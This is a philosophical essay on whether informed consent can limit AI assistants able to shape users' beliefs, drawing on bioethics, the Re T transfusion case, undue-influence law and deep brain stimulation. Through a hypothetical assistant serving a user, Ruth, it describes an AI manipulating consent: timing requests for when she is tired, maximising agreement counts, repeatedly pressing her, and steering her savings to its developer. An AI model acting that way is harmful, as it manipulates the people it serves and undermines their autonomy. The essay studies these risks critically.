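# Consent as a limit on AI systems that can influence the person who consents

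## What consent does and when it is valid

A person gives informed consent when she permits something while able to decide about it, aware of what it involves, and free of anyone else's control. Medicine came to require such consent during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos in which the doctor decided. Versions of the requirement now apply to research on human subjects, to sex and to the use of personal data. An obvious way to limit AI systems, which increasingly read people's mail, spend their money and advise them about their health, is to let them act only with the informed consent of the people they affect. But many of these systems can also influence what people believe and want. A system that can change a person's mind can produce the consent it needs, so requiring consent may do little to limit what it does.

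Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that reads her email, keeps her calendar and pays her bills. It now offers to answer personal messages from her friends and sister in her name. If it did this without asking, it or the company behind it would wrong her. If she validly agrees, she has no such complaint about the same messages. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, describe this effect as waiving a right. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a competent patient without permission commits assault, but the same cut is not assault if the patient consents.

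Consent releases someone only from duties owed to the person who consents. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) gives the example of a friend who lends you a car to get to the airport. The friend has released you from your duty not to take it, but taking it may still be wrong if your trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car. Similarly, Ruth's consent settles what the assistant owes Ruth, but her sister, who thinks she is hearing from Ruth, may have a complaint of her own.

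Valid consent is also different from a good decision. People can validly agree to things they will regret, and a person's consent can be invalid even when the act would be best for her. So the assistant's makers cannot defend an unauthorised message by showing that Ruth's friendships improved. A *consent constraint* is a rule that forbids an action unless the affected person has validly consented, however much good the action would do.

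### The conditions of validity

The usual conditions for valid consent are capacity, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. DeGrazia and Millum add authorization, a sign of agreement such as a signature or a nod.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision in light of one's own values. Someone who can choose her clothes may be unable to decide whether to join a clinical trial, so clinicians test capacity for each decision.

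On DeGrazia and Millum's account, whoever asks for consent must disclose any information that she knows, has reason to think is relevant, and thinks the other person would reasonably expect to hear. In their example, a friend offers to crack a man's sore neck. Neither knows that this is dangerous, and the man's consent is valid. In a second case, an osteopath offers to do the same thing, knowing that it is unsafe, but doesn't tell him. The man understands exactly as much in both cases, but the osteopath has used her extra knowledge to control his choice. If the assistant's makers know that users who hand over their personal messages soon stop writing any themselves, and the assistant doesn't tell Ruth, she is in the same position as the osteopath's patient.

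Writers disagree about how much a person must understand for her consent to be valid. For DeGrazia and Millum, she need only know that she is giving consent, how to signal it, and what the other party may now do. Many writers require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, they think the point of disclosure is comprehension, and they worry about research participants who mistake a trial for treatment designed for their own benefit. Ruth's consent is valid on DeGrazia and Millum's view once she understands that messages will go out under her name, but the more demanding view may also require her to have some idea of what that will do to her friendships.

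Influence matters most when judging whether consent is voluntary. *The concept of voluntary consent* (Nelson et al., 2011) defines a voluntary action as one that is intentional and substantially free of controlling influences. This definition leaves open when an influence is controlling, but the influence need not be an explicit threat. If a doctor invites her own patient into a study and he fears that his care will suffer if he declines, many bioethicists doubt that his consent is voluntary, even though she never hinted that it would.

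Information doesn't always protect people, either. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that users of social robots may be unable to decide meaningfully however much they know, because their reactions to the robots' smiles, gestures and gaze may be rooted in biology. In one experiment it cites, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background. The argument is based largely on physical robots, which tend to provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so it applies less strongly to Ruth's assistant.

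### Coercion, manipulation and persuasion

The standard classification of influences in bioethics, which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp developed with Nancy King in 1986, distinguishes coercion, persuasion and manipulation. *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare* (Osamor and Grady, 2018) summarises the three categories. Coercion uses a credible, intended threat to displace a person's own course of action. Persuasion gives her reasons and facts that she remains free to resist. Manipulation is any intentional and effective influence in between, which either changes her options without coercing her or changes how she sees them by means other than persuasion.

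The assistant coerces Ruth if it threatens to let her bills go unpaid until she agrees. It persuades her if it points out that she left forty messages unanswered last month, reminds her that she said she minded, and explains what might go wrong if it took over. It manipulates her if it raises the subject only at eleven at night because its records show she agrees to most things when she is tired.

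Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that the middle category is far too broad, since it includes a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife after a hard day. She also objects to the test that Faden, Beauchamp and King use to decide when manipulation undermines autonomy, which depends partly on how hard the influence is to resist. Ruth can easily say no to the eleven o'clock question. The problem is that she has no idea why it arrives at eleven. Blumenthal-Barby would ask whether the influence blocks or burdens Ruth's options, whether Ruth is aware of it and of how it works, and what she would think of it if she were.

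Writers on AI tend to use the word "manipulation" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Definitions differ, but most cover influence that deceives people or bypasses or exploits their reasoning. It may not be possible to tell from a message alone whether it is manipulative. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent nudges a person to stand up. The nudge may serve her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same nudge may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule.

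DeGrazia and Millum think that manipulation does not automatically invalidate consent. They describe a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy because of the side effects. His doctors have already told him everything, so they send in a young colleague who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes and scolds him a little, and he agrees to the treatment. His consent would be invalid if she had lied to him or threatened him. But he has the information and options he needs to decide by his own values, so they count his consent as valid, though the manipulation still needs a justification. If they are right, a consent constraint would permit much of what a charming assistant might do to Ruth, and a ban on manipulation has to be a separate rule. They do insist that manipulation is permissible only in exceptional cases, partly because frequent use would destroy trust, and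 an assistant that manipulated people this way every day could hardly count as an exception.

### Consent as a constraint and consent as a goal

The philosopher Robert Nozick held that rights are *side constraints*, meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than being a quantity to increase. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z, and fewer people would then be killed in violation of their rights. By the same reasoning, the assistant may not read Ruth's private diary without permission to learn how to get her permission for three other things.

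Now suppose the assistant's designers make consent a goal. Let *a* be a course of action the assistant could take, including what it says and when, and let *N(a)* be the number of agreements that follow. The assistant picks the *a* with the highest expected *N(a)*. Say a plain description of the message service, shown to a hundred users at noon, gets 40 agreements, and a vaguer one, shown at eleven at night, gets 70. The assistant uses the vaguer one because it gets more agreements, even if nobody designed the assistant to manipulate anyone. It can also get more agreements by splitting one permission into ten, finding new things to ask for, and making its users more agreeable in general.

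Counting only *valid* consents helps less than one might hope, because validity has to be measured somehow, perhaps with a short comprehension quiz, and the system then scores best by getting people through the quiz. Products that developers optimise for user engagement raise a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report* cites multiple studies in which such products, including some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Engagement is a different target from consent, but both scores depend on how a person responds, and a system can raise either score by influencing that person.

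When consent is a constraint, the system gets no reward for obtaining consent itself. If Ruth refuses, the assistant complies by leaving her messages alone. But most systems have some other goal, and a refusal may interfere with that goal. If the assistant scores points for every message it handles, it needs her to agree. If the constraint covers sending messages but not the conversations beforehand, its best plan is to persuade her before asking for consent. The incentive to persuade her disappears only if the assistant does equally well whether she agrees or refuses.

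Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, helps explain why this seems wrong even when the person keeps a veto. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her will. She has complete control over what happens, but something is still badly wrong because her husband does not let her consent guide him. A system that treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around is somewhat like this husband, though Healey is writing about close relationships, and it is not obvious that a person can have one with software.

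### The babysitter

Ramana Kumar, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Consent across power differentials* (2024) that a hard problem would remain even if an AI system had no agenda of its own. He asks the reader to imagine babysitting a child whose preferences you want to respect. You know from experience what the child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different environments, and your own manner is part of the environment. The child will want to draw if you put crayons on the table, or to go to the park if you leave the coats by the door. Even if you don't care which the child wants, you have to put things somewhere, and you can foresee the effect. You can therefore affect any sign of the child's wishes, "even inadvertently", as Kumar puts it.

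This is hard to fit into the Faden and Beauchamp scheme, which counts only intentional influence as manipulation. The babysitter may intend nothing, and an assistant that has only learned which wordings people tend to say yes to may not have intentions in the ordinary sense.

Unlike a child, Ruth can switch the assistant off or ask a friend what he thinks. But Kumar lists prediction, speed and private knowledge among the forms of power, and an assistant with years of her correspondence may have much more of all three than she does.

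He tentatively offers two answers. One is to reduce the difference in power itself and make decisions jointly. He suspects this may be the only true solution, but he doubts that it can be fully achieved and leaves open what form the joint decisions should take. For Ruth, it might mean an assistant that is not allowed to consult its records of when she tends to agree, or a second adviser with no stake in the answer. Either would be somewhat less convenient for her.

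Kumar's other answer is recourse. He thinks it is too simple to picture consent as a single round in which the parties exchange information, agree and act, because people also need room to change their minds and to notice things they could not have seen at the start. Ruth could have a log of every message sent in her name, and a way to stop the service and recover her old arrangements. These measures deal well with mistakes she comes to recognise, but they help her less if the service has changed what she would recognise as a mistake.

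### Three points at which influence can enter

An AI system can influence a person's decision before it asks for consent. For several weeks, the assistant opens Ruth's morning summary with the messages she hasn't answered. Every item is accurate, but by the time the assistant offers to take over, she feels permanently behind. The offer itself may be fully open and honest, and someone who checked only that conversation would find nothing wrong with it.

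It can also come in through how the question is asked, including the wording, the order of the facts, the default and the time of day. DeGrazia and Millum describe a study in which patients in a clinic waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, and then made a hypothetical choice. One video ended with the statement that 99% of patients have none of the complications, and the other ended with the statement that one in 100 has them. When the procedure's only purpose was to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who saw the first version said they would agree to it. The two statements carry the same information, so both would pass a check for accuracy.

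The third route is *the act consented to*. After six months Ruth has lost the habit of writing to her friends, and they have grown used to the assistant's cheerful replies. If asked now, she says she is delighted. This is *later approval*, which is given after a change has altered the person, whereas *prior consent* is given before the change. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it alters what people know or what they most care about in ways they cannot fully grasp beforehand. According to the entry on informed consent, some hold that a person can still validly agree to such an experience, provided she knows how poorly she understands it. On that view, Ruth's original consent may be valid. But her delight now is not good evidence that consenting was wise, because she could be just as delighted if the arrangement had simply worn down her interest in her friends.

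### The regress

Requiring the assistant to get Ruth's consent before influencing her is a natural response to the problem that influence can spoil consent, but applied strictly, the rule would never let it start the conversation. Asking for consent is also an influence, because the assistant has to choose its words and timing, and it can predict that some choices will get a yes more often than others. It would therefore need permission to ask for permission to influence her, permission to ask for that, and so on.

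The regress would end at honest persuasion if some influences need no consent. DeGrazia and Millum's account allows this, since it requires consent only where an act would otherwise violate a right, and honest persuasion violates none. This answer mostly works among people, because a speaker can only roughly predict how a listener will respond to each phrasing. It works less well for a system that can forecast Ruth's answer to every honest version of the question, because the system could choose the version that gets her to say yes.

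Or the chain might start with something Ruth does unprompted. On the day she installs the assistant, she could tell it that it may nag her about exercise but must never bring up her friends. This prior consent to a kind of influence is useful, but it covers only what she thought of that day, and the company's advertising may already have influenced her. Blumenthal-Barby's question of what a person would think of an influence if she knew of it could help fill some of the gaps, but Ruth's answer may depend on how the assistant has already influenced her opinions.

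So some rule has to govern what the assistant may say to Ruth before she consents. The rule might set the wording of the request, or forbid the assistant from using her past responses to choose when to ask. Ruth can help write the rule, but its authority cannot rest only on consent that the assistant itself obtained from her.

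## A hospital patient pressed by a relative

In *Re T (Adult: Refusal of Treatment)* (1992), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a young woman, Miss T, had refused blood transfusions herself or had only repeated what her mother wanted. The doctors worked under a rule very close to a consent constraint. In England, treating a competent adult against her refusal is a civil wrong and may be a crime, even if the treatment would save her life. Anyone who could get Miss T to refuse could therefore stop the doctors from treating her.

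### Miss T and her mother

Miss T's parents separated when she was three. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, and her father rejected the faith, which forbids blood transfusions. Her mother won custody on condition that she did not bring the girl up as a Witness, but she only partly complied. Miss T never joined the faith. At 17 or 18 she moved in with her father's mother, and later with a boyfriend. A month or two before the events of the case, she told her father that she was not a Witness.

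Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident on 1 July 1992. Three days later she went into hospital with severe chest pain, probably from pneumonia. Staff gave her oxygen and repeated doses of pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. The next afternoon her mother spent some time alone with her. When a nurse joined them at 5 pm, Miss T said "out of the blue" that she did not want a blood transfusion, though nobody had suggested one. That night she went into labour, and her mother rode alone with her in the ambulance to the maternity unit a few hundred yards away. Soon afterwards she told the midwife that she did not want a transfusion.

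She then asked a doctor, "You can use other things though, can't you, like sugar solutions?" He said that other fluids could expand the blood, though they carried oxygen less well, and that a Caesarean did not often require a transfusion. She signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. The baby was stillborn. An abscess formed in Miss T's lungs, and she was soon unconscious on a ventilator. Her anaesthetist would have given her blood at once but for the refusal.

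Her father and her boyfriend went to court. The judge, Ward J, heard the doctor by telephone late at night and allowed a transfusion, because the doctor described Miss T as drowsy and not fully rational when she signed. At the full hearing two days later, the doctor took most of this back. Ward J then found that she had been competent on the Sunday, and that her mother had influenced her without destroying her will. He still allowed the transfusion, because her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed. She had refused blood believing that she was unlikely to need it and that there was a substitute.

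The Court of Appeal upheld the result but doubted the reasoning. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, saw abundant evidence both that Miss T had been too ill to decide and that her mother's influence had invalidated any decision she made. Butler-Sloss LJ did not overturn the finding that Miss T had capacity, and based her conclusion on undue influence. The judges did not know what the mother had said, because Miss T had never been able to tell anyone and the mother chose not to give evidence. They relied heavily on timing, since Miss T had twice raised the subject of blood transfusions unprompted, both times just after being alone with her mother.

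### Whose decision it was

Lord Donaldson held that a patient's family may persuade her as strongly as they like, so long as the decision remains her own. Her doctors have to consider whether she means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because the pressure has left her unable to think and decide for herself. He told doctors to look in particular at the strength of the patient's will and her relationship with the persuader.

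The strength of a patient's will matters because the pressure needed to overbear it varies with her condition. Butler-Sloss LJ cited a judge's observation in an 1886 probate case that merely talking to a dying man and pressing something on him may tire him so much that he agrees for the sake of quiet. What Miss T's mother said might not have moved her daughter on an ordinary day, but that Sunday Miss T had gone a night without rest, was in pain, and had been taking narcotics for more than 24 hours.

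The relationship also matters because the same arguments can have more influence when they come from a parent. A stranger could have argued to Miss T that transfusion was a sin, but she would have had no wish to please him, and he had not taught her as a child. So even a full transcript of what her mother said would not have settled whether the mother's influence was undue.

One difficulty with the test is that people quite properly do things to satisfy someone else. A man who has his hernia repaired because his wife keeps urging him to has still made his own decision. Staughton LJ, the third judge, pointed out that every decision results from some influence. He could say only that the influence must lead the patient to depart from her own wishes to an extent that the law regards as undue, which is nearly circular. Butler-Sloss LJ quoted a more helpful wills case from 1868, in which the judge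 said that a person making a will "may be led but not driven", and that pressure is improper if it overpowers her volition without convincing her judgment. The man with the hernia may well think his wife is right. There is little sign that Miss T's mother had convinced her, since Miss T lived outside the faith and her father testified that she would take blood rather than die.

A finding of undue influence also gives someone else the power to decide. Once the judges decided that Miss T's refusal was invalid, her doctors could treat her as they thought best, because she was unable to make a new one. Lord Donaldson added that any doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life. One critic told The Independent that doctors now had to investigate patients' families when they should be caring for the patients. A doctor who disliked a patient's refusal might also be tempted to blame it on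 an overbearing relative. Lord Donaldson tried to limit this by insisting that a competent refusal binds even if the reasons for it are irrational or unknown, and by telling hospitals to take serious doubts to a court.

### Passing a capacity test under pressure

Could a better test of Miss T's mental state have caught the problem? The usual approach goes back to *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), in which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso identified four abilities in the legal standards for competence. The patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her own situation and its consequences, and reason about the options.

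Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, explains how clinicians test these abilities. His example is a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor asks what she has decided, then asks her to explain in her own words her condition, the proposed surgery, and the alternatives and their risks. To test appreciation, the doctor asks what she believes will happen to her without treatment. She fails this part if she can recite that gangrene kills but insists that her own foot is healthy. Finally, the doctor asks how she reached her choice and why she prefers it to the other options. This question tests how she reasons, so she can pass even if everyone around her thinks her choice is foolish.

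Doctors are unreliable when they improvise these judgments. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians who watched videotaped assessments agreed about as often as they would have by chance (kappa 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Giving physicians specific legal criteria raised kappa to 0.46. The most widely used formal instrument, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, is a structured interview of about 20 minutes that covers the patient's own situation and scores each ability separately. It has no pass mark, so the clinician still has to decide whether the patient is competent. In practice, clinicians require more ability when the stakes are higher, a "sliding scale" that Lord Donaldson also endorsed.

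A rested Miss T could show all four abilities in this interview. She could say clearly that she does not want blood, explain what a transfusion is for, accept that she may die without one, and give as her reason that her mother would never forgive her and she could not bear to live with that. Her mother may still have spent the whole afternoon pressing her until she gave in. The interviewer would learn that she weighed her mother's feelings, but not whether she would give the same answer after a week away from her mother.

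Butler-Sloss LJ accepted that Miss T had capacity and still found that the decision was not genuinely hers. A capacity interview would reveal pressure only if it had become so severe that the patient could no longer reason. Appelbaum recommends bringing a trusted confidant into the conversation when fear or anxiety stops a patient from taking in information. This is sensible for most patients, but it might have made things worse for Miss T, because one of the people at her bedside who could have filled that role was her mother, the relative who had pressed her.

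### False beliefs

Miss T also mistakenly believed that there was an adequate substitute for blood. Lord Donaldson said that misinforming a patient, even innocently, may invalidate her consent or her refusal. Many bioethicists would say this is because a person who acts on a false belief is not fully governing herself. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that this explanation is wrong.

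Taylor imagines a patient who will take a blood-pressure drug only if it has no sexual side effects. In one version, his physician knows it has them and lies, because she has decided he ought to take it. In another, the physician sincerely believes it has none. In a third, she knows about them but gives him someone else's list of side effects, which omits them, because she is lazy and does not care whether he takes the drug. The patient has the same false belief in all three versions. Taylor thinks only the liar reduces the patient's autonomy, because only she set out to make his decision for him. The lazy physician would have told him the truth if he had asked.

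Taylor defends this with the story of Seamus, a Scot who learned about American wildlife from Disney cartoons and believes that raccoons are a few inches long. When he meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor argues that the size of raccoons makes Seamus's belief false but cannot settle whether he directed himself to make the call. He also objects that, on the usual view, most people would not be acting autonomously most of the time. For example, a woman who agrees to go out with Jill, not knowing that Jack is available and would have been her first choice, would not be acting autonomously.

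The philosopher Sarah Buss, whom Taylor quotes, gives the main reason for thinking otherwise. If a woman does something only because she mistakes it for something else, there is an obvious sense in which she never authorised what she is doing. Taylor's raccoon argument also seems to have a gap. He allows facts outside a person to affect her autonomy if they concern her mental states, which is why the lying physician's intentions matter. But a mismatch between Seamus's belief and the actual raccoons also concerns his mental states. It is hard to see why only the physician's intentions should count, unless we already take autonomy to mean freedom from control by other people.

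Taylor thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so this dispute matters less than it might seem. He describes a woman whose religion forbids cutting the skin. She agrees to a biopsy, thinking it will be done through a tube down her throat, and wakes to find that the surgeon has cut her. Taylor thinks she was autonomous throughout but did not consent to being cut. He would therefore still require doctors to inform their patients, and would require both that a patient consents and that the consent is her own. The two objections to Miss T's refusal fit this distinction fairly well. Ward J thought she had never refused blood in circumstances like these, and Butler-Sloss LJ thought the refusal was not really hers.

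A mistaken refusal may still have more force than a mistaken agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, under current practice, doctors may not strap down a competent adult and operate on him, even if he refused safe, useful surgery because of a simple misunderstanding. Miss T's doctors could set aside her mistaken refusal partly because she was unconscious and they could not correct the mistake. If she had been awake, they would have had to explain it and ask her again.

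### Presuming influence, and advice from outside

Courts dealing with money and property have rules for handling influence that nobody else witnessed. Butler-Sloss and Staughton LJJ both held that these rules do not apply to medical treatment. There is good reason to be cautious about applying them there, because if judges presumed undue influence whenever a patient refused life-saving treatment after talking to a trusted relative, they would uphold few religious refusals. But the property rules deal with the same problem of proof, and they are far more detailed than the medical ones.

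The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls said that a person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it, but she can shift the burden by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence that he had pressed them, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

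For some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, the complainant does not have to prove trust. Judges take it as given that one party had influence over the other, but not that he misused it. Marriage is not one of these relationships. In every case, the transaction must still call for an explanation before courts presume undue influence. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls remarked, they would have to presume it whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present.

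The wives' dispute was with the banks, which could hardly find out what a husband had said at home. Lord Nicholls thought they should not try, since the questions would outrage many wives. He held instead that whenever someone offers to guarantee a partner's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands what this means in practice. The bank can explain the risks to her in a private meeting, which banks dislike, or rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he has advised her.

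In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court extended this trigger to loans that are partly joint and partly for one partner's own debts. A couple had borrowed £384,000, including £39,500 to pay off the man's car loan and credit card. The Court of Appeal had asked whether the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held instead that the trigger applies whenever more than a trivial part of the loan goes to one partner's debts, because a lender can see that from the transaction itself.

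The judges in *Etridge* acknowledged that independent advice has limits. A wife may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under her husband's influence, so whether a solicitor's advice freed her from it depends on the evidence. The wives' lawyers called the system a charade in which the advice was often perfunctory. The solicitor may even act for the husband as well. Lord Bingham thought the required steps would more or less eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. Advice is much more useful to a wife who does not know how large the debt is than to one who knows and is afraid to say no.

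### If the persuader is an AI adviser

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant, which pays her bills, recommends that she move her savings into an account run by its developer. She has relied on it for two years and no longer checks what it tells her about money.

Lord Donaldson's two considerations apply to Ruth with little change. She will resist less when she is ill or exhausted, and she will find it harder to argue with an adviser she depends on. Dependence may be even stronger among people who use AI for company. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes the legal scholar Clare Huntington's proposal to adapt family law's principles of vulnerability, duty and care to AI companions, whose users get something like the emotional experience of therapy without its safeguards.

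A bigger change is how long the assistant can persist. Miss T's mother had part of an afternoon and a short ambulance ride to persuade her, but the assistant can bring up the savings account every morning for a year without getting tired or embarrassed, and each reminder would look like ordinary persuasion. The judge in the 1868 wills case recognised that a person may give in to repeated requests for the sake of peace and quiet, but he did not need to say how many were too many. A limit would be easy to set for software. For example, once Ruth had refused, the assistant might have to wait six months before raising the subject again, unless she raised it first.

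The presumption of undue influence would suit Ruth's case in one respect, because it puts the burden of explanation on the party more likely to have the evidence. The developer may have records of every conversation and of the experiments behind the assistant's wording, whereas Ruth has only her memory. Moving all her savings to the developer would plainly call for an explanation. But an assistant can also gain a great deal through a long series of small requests, such as for a cheap subscription, access to one more account, or permission to renew things automatically. Each is as unremarkable as a Christmas present, so the presumption might never arise.

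It is also unclear who would have exercised the influence. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, while AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define. A court looking for the person who abused Ruth's trust might find only employees who had never heard of her. This is also a problem for Taylor's account, on which only someone who intends to control a decision can reduce another person's autonomy. An assistant that has merely learned which phrases get agreement might then do no more harm to Ruth's autonomy than the lazy physician did to her patient's. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would hold the deployer responsible, with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that depend on how the system is designed and marketed and how users rely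 on it. This seems more workable than looking for intentions in the software, since the deployer chose the assistant's goals and receives the money.

Independent advice is the hardest part to carry over to AI assistants. An hour with a solicitor is reasonable for a mortgage, but Ruth takes advice from her assistant several times a day. A rule would have to specify which decisions need a second opinion. It could perhaps cover every recommendation from which the developer stands to profit, which, like the *Waller-Edwards* trigger, would be easy to apply. The adviser would also need a way to reach Ruth without going through the assistant. If the assistant reads her email, it will also read the adviser's letter and can quickly prepare an answer to every point.

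A second AI system would be cheap and always available. But if the same developer built it, Ruth would be roughly in the position of a wife who shares her husband's solicitor. If a rival built it, the rival may have its own interest in persuading her. She could ask her sister, but her sister may put the question to the same assistant.

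## A brain implant that changes the patient who agreed to it

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a man whose brain implant took away his ability to decide about his treatment. His doctors could ask him again by changing the implant's settings, whereas nobody could ask Miss T again because she was unconscious when the court considered her refusal.

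### The patient and his choice

The patient was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. In this treatment, called deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest sends current through the electrodes, and doctors can adjust the current or switch it off from outside the body. *Agency and intervention* (Roskies, 2015) describes how a person who can barely walk or speak clearly may seem almost free of symptoms as soon as the current comes on.

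The stimulation let this patient move reasonably well, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, the mania lifted and his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled these symptoms without making him manic. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage daily tasks.

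His doctors asked him to choose while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose to receive stimulation and be hospitalized, so he entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

Later accounts agree about the choice but differ on how he came to face it. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, write that his decision-making collapsed when the stimulator came on, whereas in the original report he was admitted three years after the treatment began. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, say that the margin between too little stimulation and too much shrank as his disease progressed. Leentjens was also the first author of the original report. In this version the man's choice looks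 better informed, because he would have known from experience what the stimulator could do for him and would have seen the side effects grow.

### Why the doctors asked him in that state

The main reason was that he could weigh the options only without the stimulation. If his doctors had asked him while he was manic, he might have given the same answer, but they would have learned little from it. Meier and D'Sa point out that English law requires all practicable steps to help a patient reach capacity. They conclude that whenever a patient with a stimulator seems unable to decide, clinicians should try the opposite setting.

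For some patients this means switching the device on. In one of Meier and D'Sa's invented cases, a woman with epilepsy has seizures without stimulation and can make complex decisions only with it. So the argument for asking the Dutch patient with the device off does not depend on an untreated brain being more genuine.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon considers whether the bedridden patient's distress at losing control of his body could have impaired his reasoning. Glannon replies that the patient showed no obvious emotional impairment, that even depression does not by itself remove capacity, and that a desperate person can still decide rationally. This seems right about capacity, but the patient compared the two options while suffering from one of them. That may have affected his choice, just as someone with a raging toothache may agree to an extraction he would have declined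 the day before.

On the other hand, the man had tried both options, which few people choosing between two very different lives have done. His doctors could not have worked out the answer for him, since people rank such losses differently. Glannon mentions Freud, who had painful oral cancer for years and took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he wanted to think clearly.

### What his choice expressed

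Glannon finds the case paradoxical because the man used his autonomy to enter a state in which he would lose it. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested in 2013 that he may have had another reason. Perhaps he felt more like himself when stimulated, and his life without stimulation felt alien to him. If so, respecting his competence might favor one state and respecting his authentic self the other.

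Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this speculative, because only the patient's own testimony could support it. Kraemer presented it only as a possibility, but a simpler explanation is that the patient wanted to be able to move. Another reply, *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), rejects the contrast between authenticity and autonomy. It argues that authenticity is part of the autonomy that deserves respect, so finding a patient competent cannot by itself show that their choice is autonomous.

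Glannon also asks whether the manic man was enough like the man who made the choice that he could count as its beneficiary. Glannon thinks he was, since the manic man could probably remember being unable to move and feel relief that he now could. Leentjens and colleagues are less worried about identity. They note that divorce and widowhood also force people to revise their idea of who they are, and they say that what matters ethically is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating.

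### Prior consent

The stimulated man could not make the decision, so it was fairly easy to choose between his two states. The choice is harder when a change leaves someone competent but wanting different things, because she can make a valid decision both before and after it. The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known reason to doubt that asking her beforehand is enough.

Paul asks you to imagine that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and tell you it is wonderful, but they cannot explain what it is like to anyone who is still human. You cannot work out how much you would value life as a vampire without living it. Becoming one would also replace some of the preferences you now use to judge lives. Paul thinks having a first child is similar.

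Surveying a thousand vampires would not fill the gap, because they would all judge with vampire preferences, so the survey would test later approval. Paul suggests that you might instead choose based on whether you want to discover who you would become. This makes the choice intelligible, but it is a weak safeguard, since a curious enough person could agree to almost anything.

Consent to brain stimulation has some of the same weakness. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after an operation on the same part of the brain, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current. A consent form can mention poor impulse control, but few patients reading this would imagine such behaviour. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*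 accepts that unintended effects can undermine a patient's autonomy even though the patient agreed to the treatment, but adds that the intended effects can strengthen it, for example by helping them resist a compulsion.

Prior consent is much more informative if a person can try the change and then return to their earlier state. The Dutch patient's second decision was better than his first in this respect, because he had lived through mania by the time he chose the ward. Before the surgery, he could only have heard about it as a risk.

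### Later approval

The alternative is to wait and see whether the person is glad. Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2018) describe Mr. B, who had never been a music lover until he received stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He loved Johnny Cash only while the current was on. If asked during stimulation whether his new taste was an improvement, he would presumably have said yes. But anything that made him love Johnny Cash would also make him glad to be listening to him, so his gladness shows only that his taste had changed.

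The same problem arises when the stakes are much higher. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a patient named Leggett, whose implant made her feel like an entirely new person. She had never before had a self she could trust, and she said of the device, "We became one." She may well be right that it was good for her, but a device that had merely made her content with whatever it did might have led her to say much the same.

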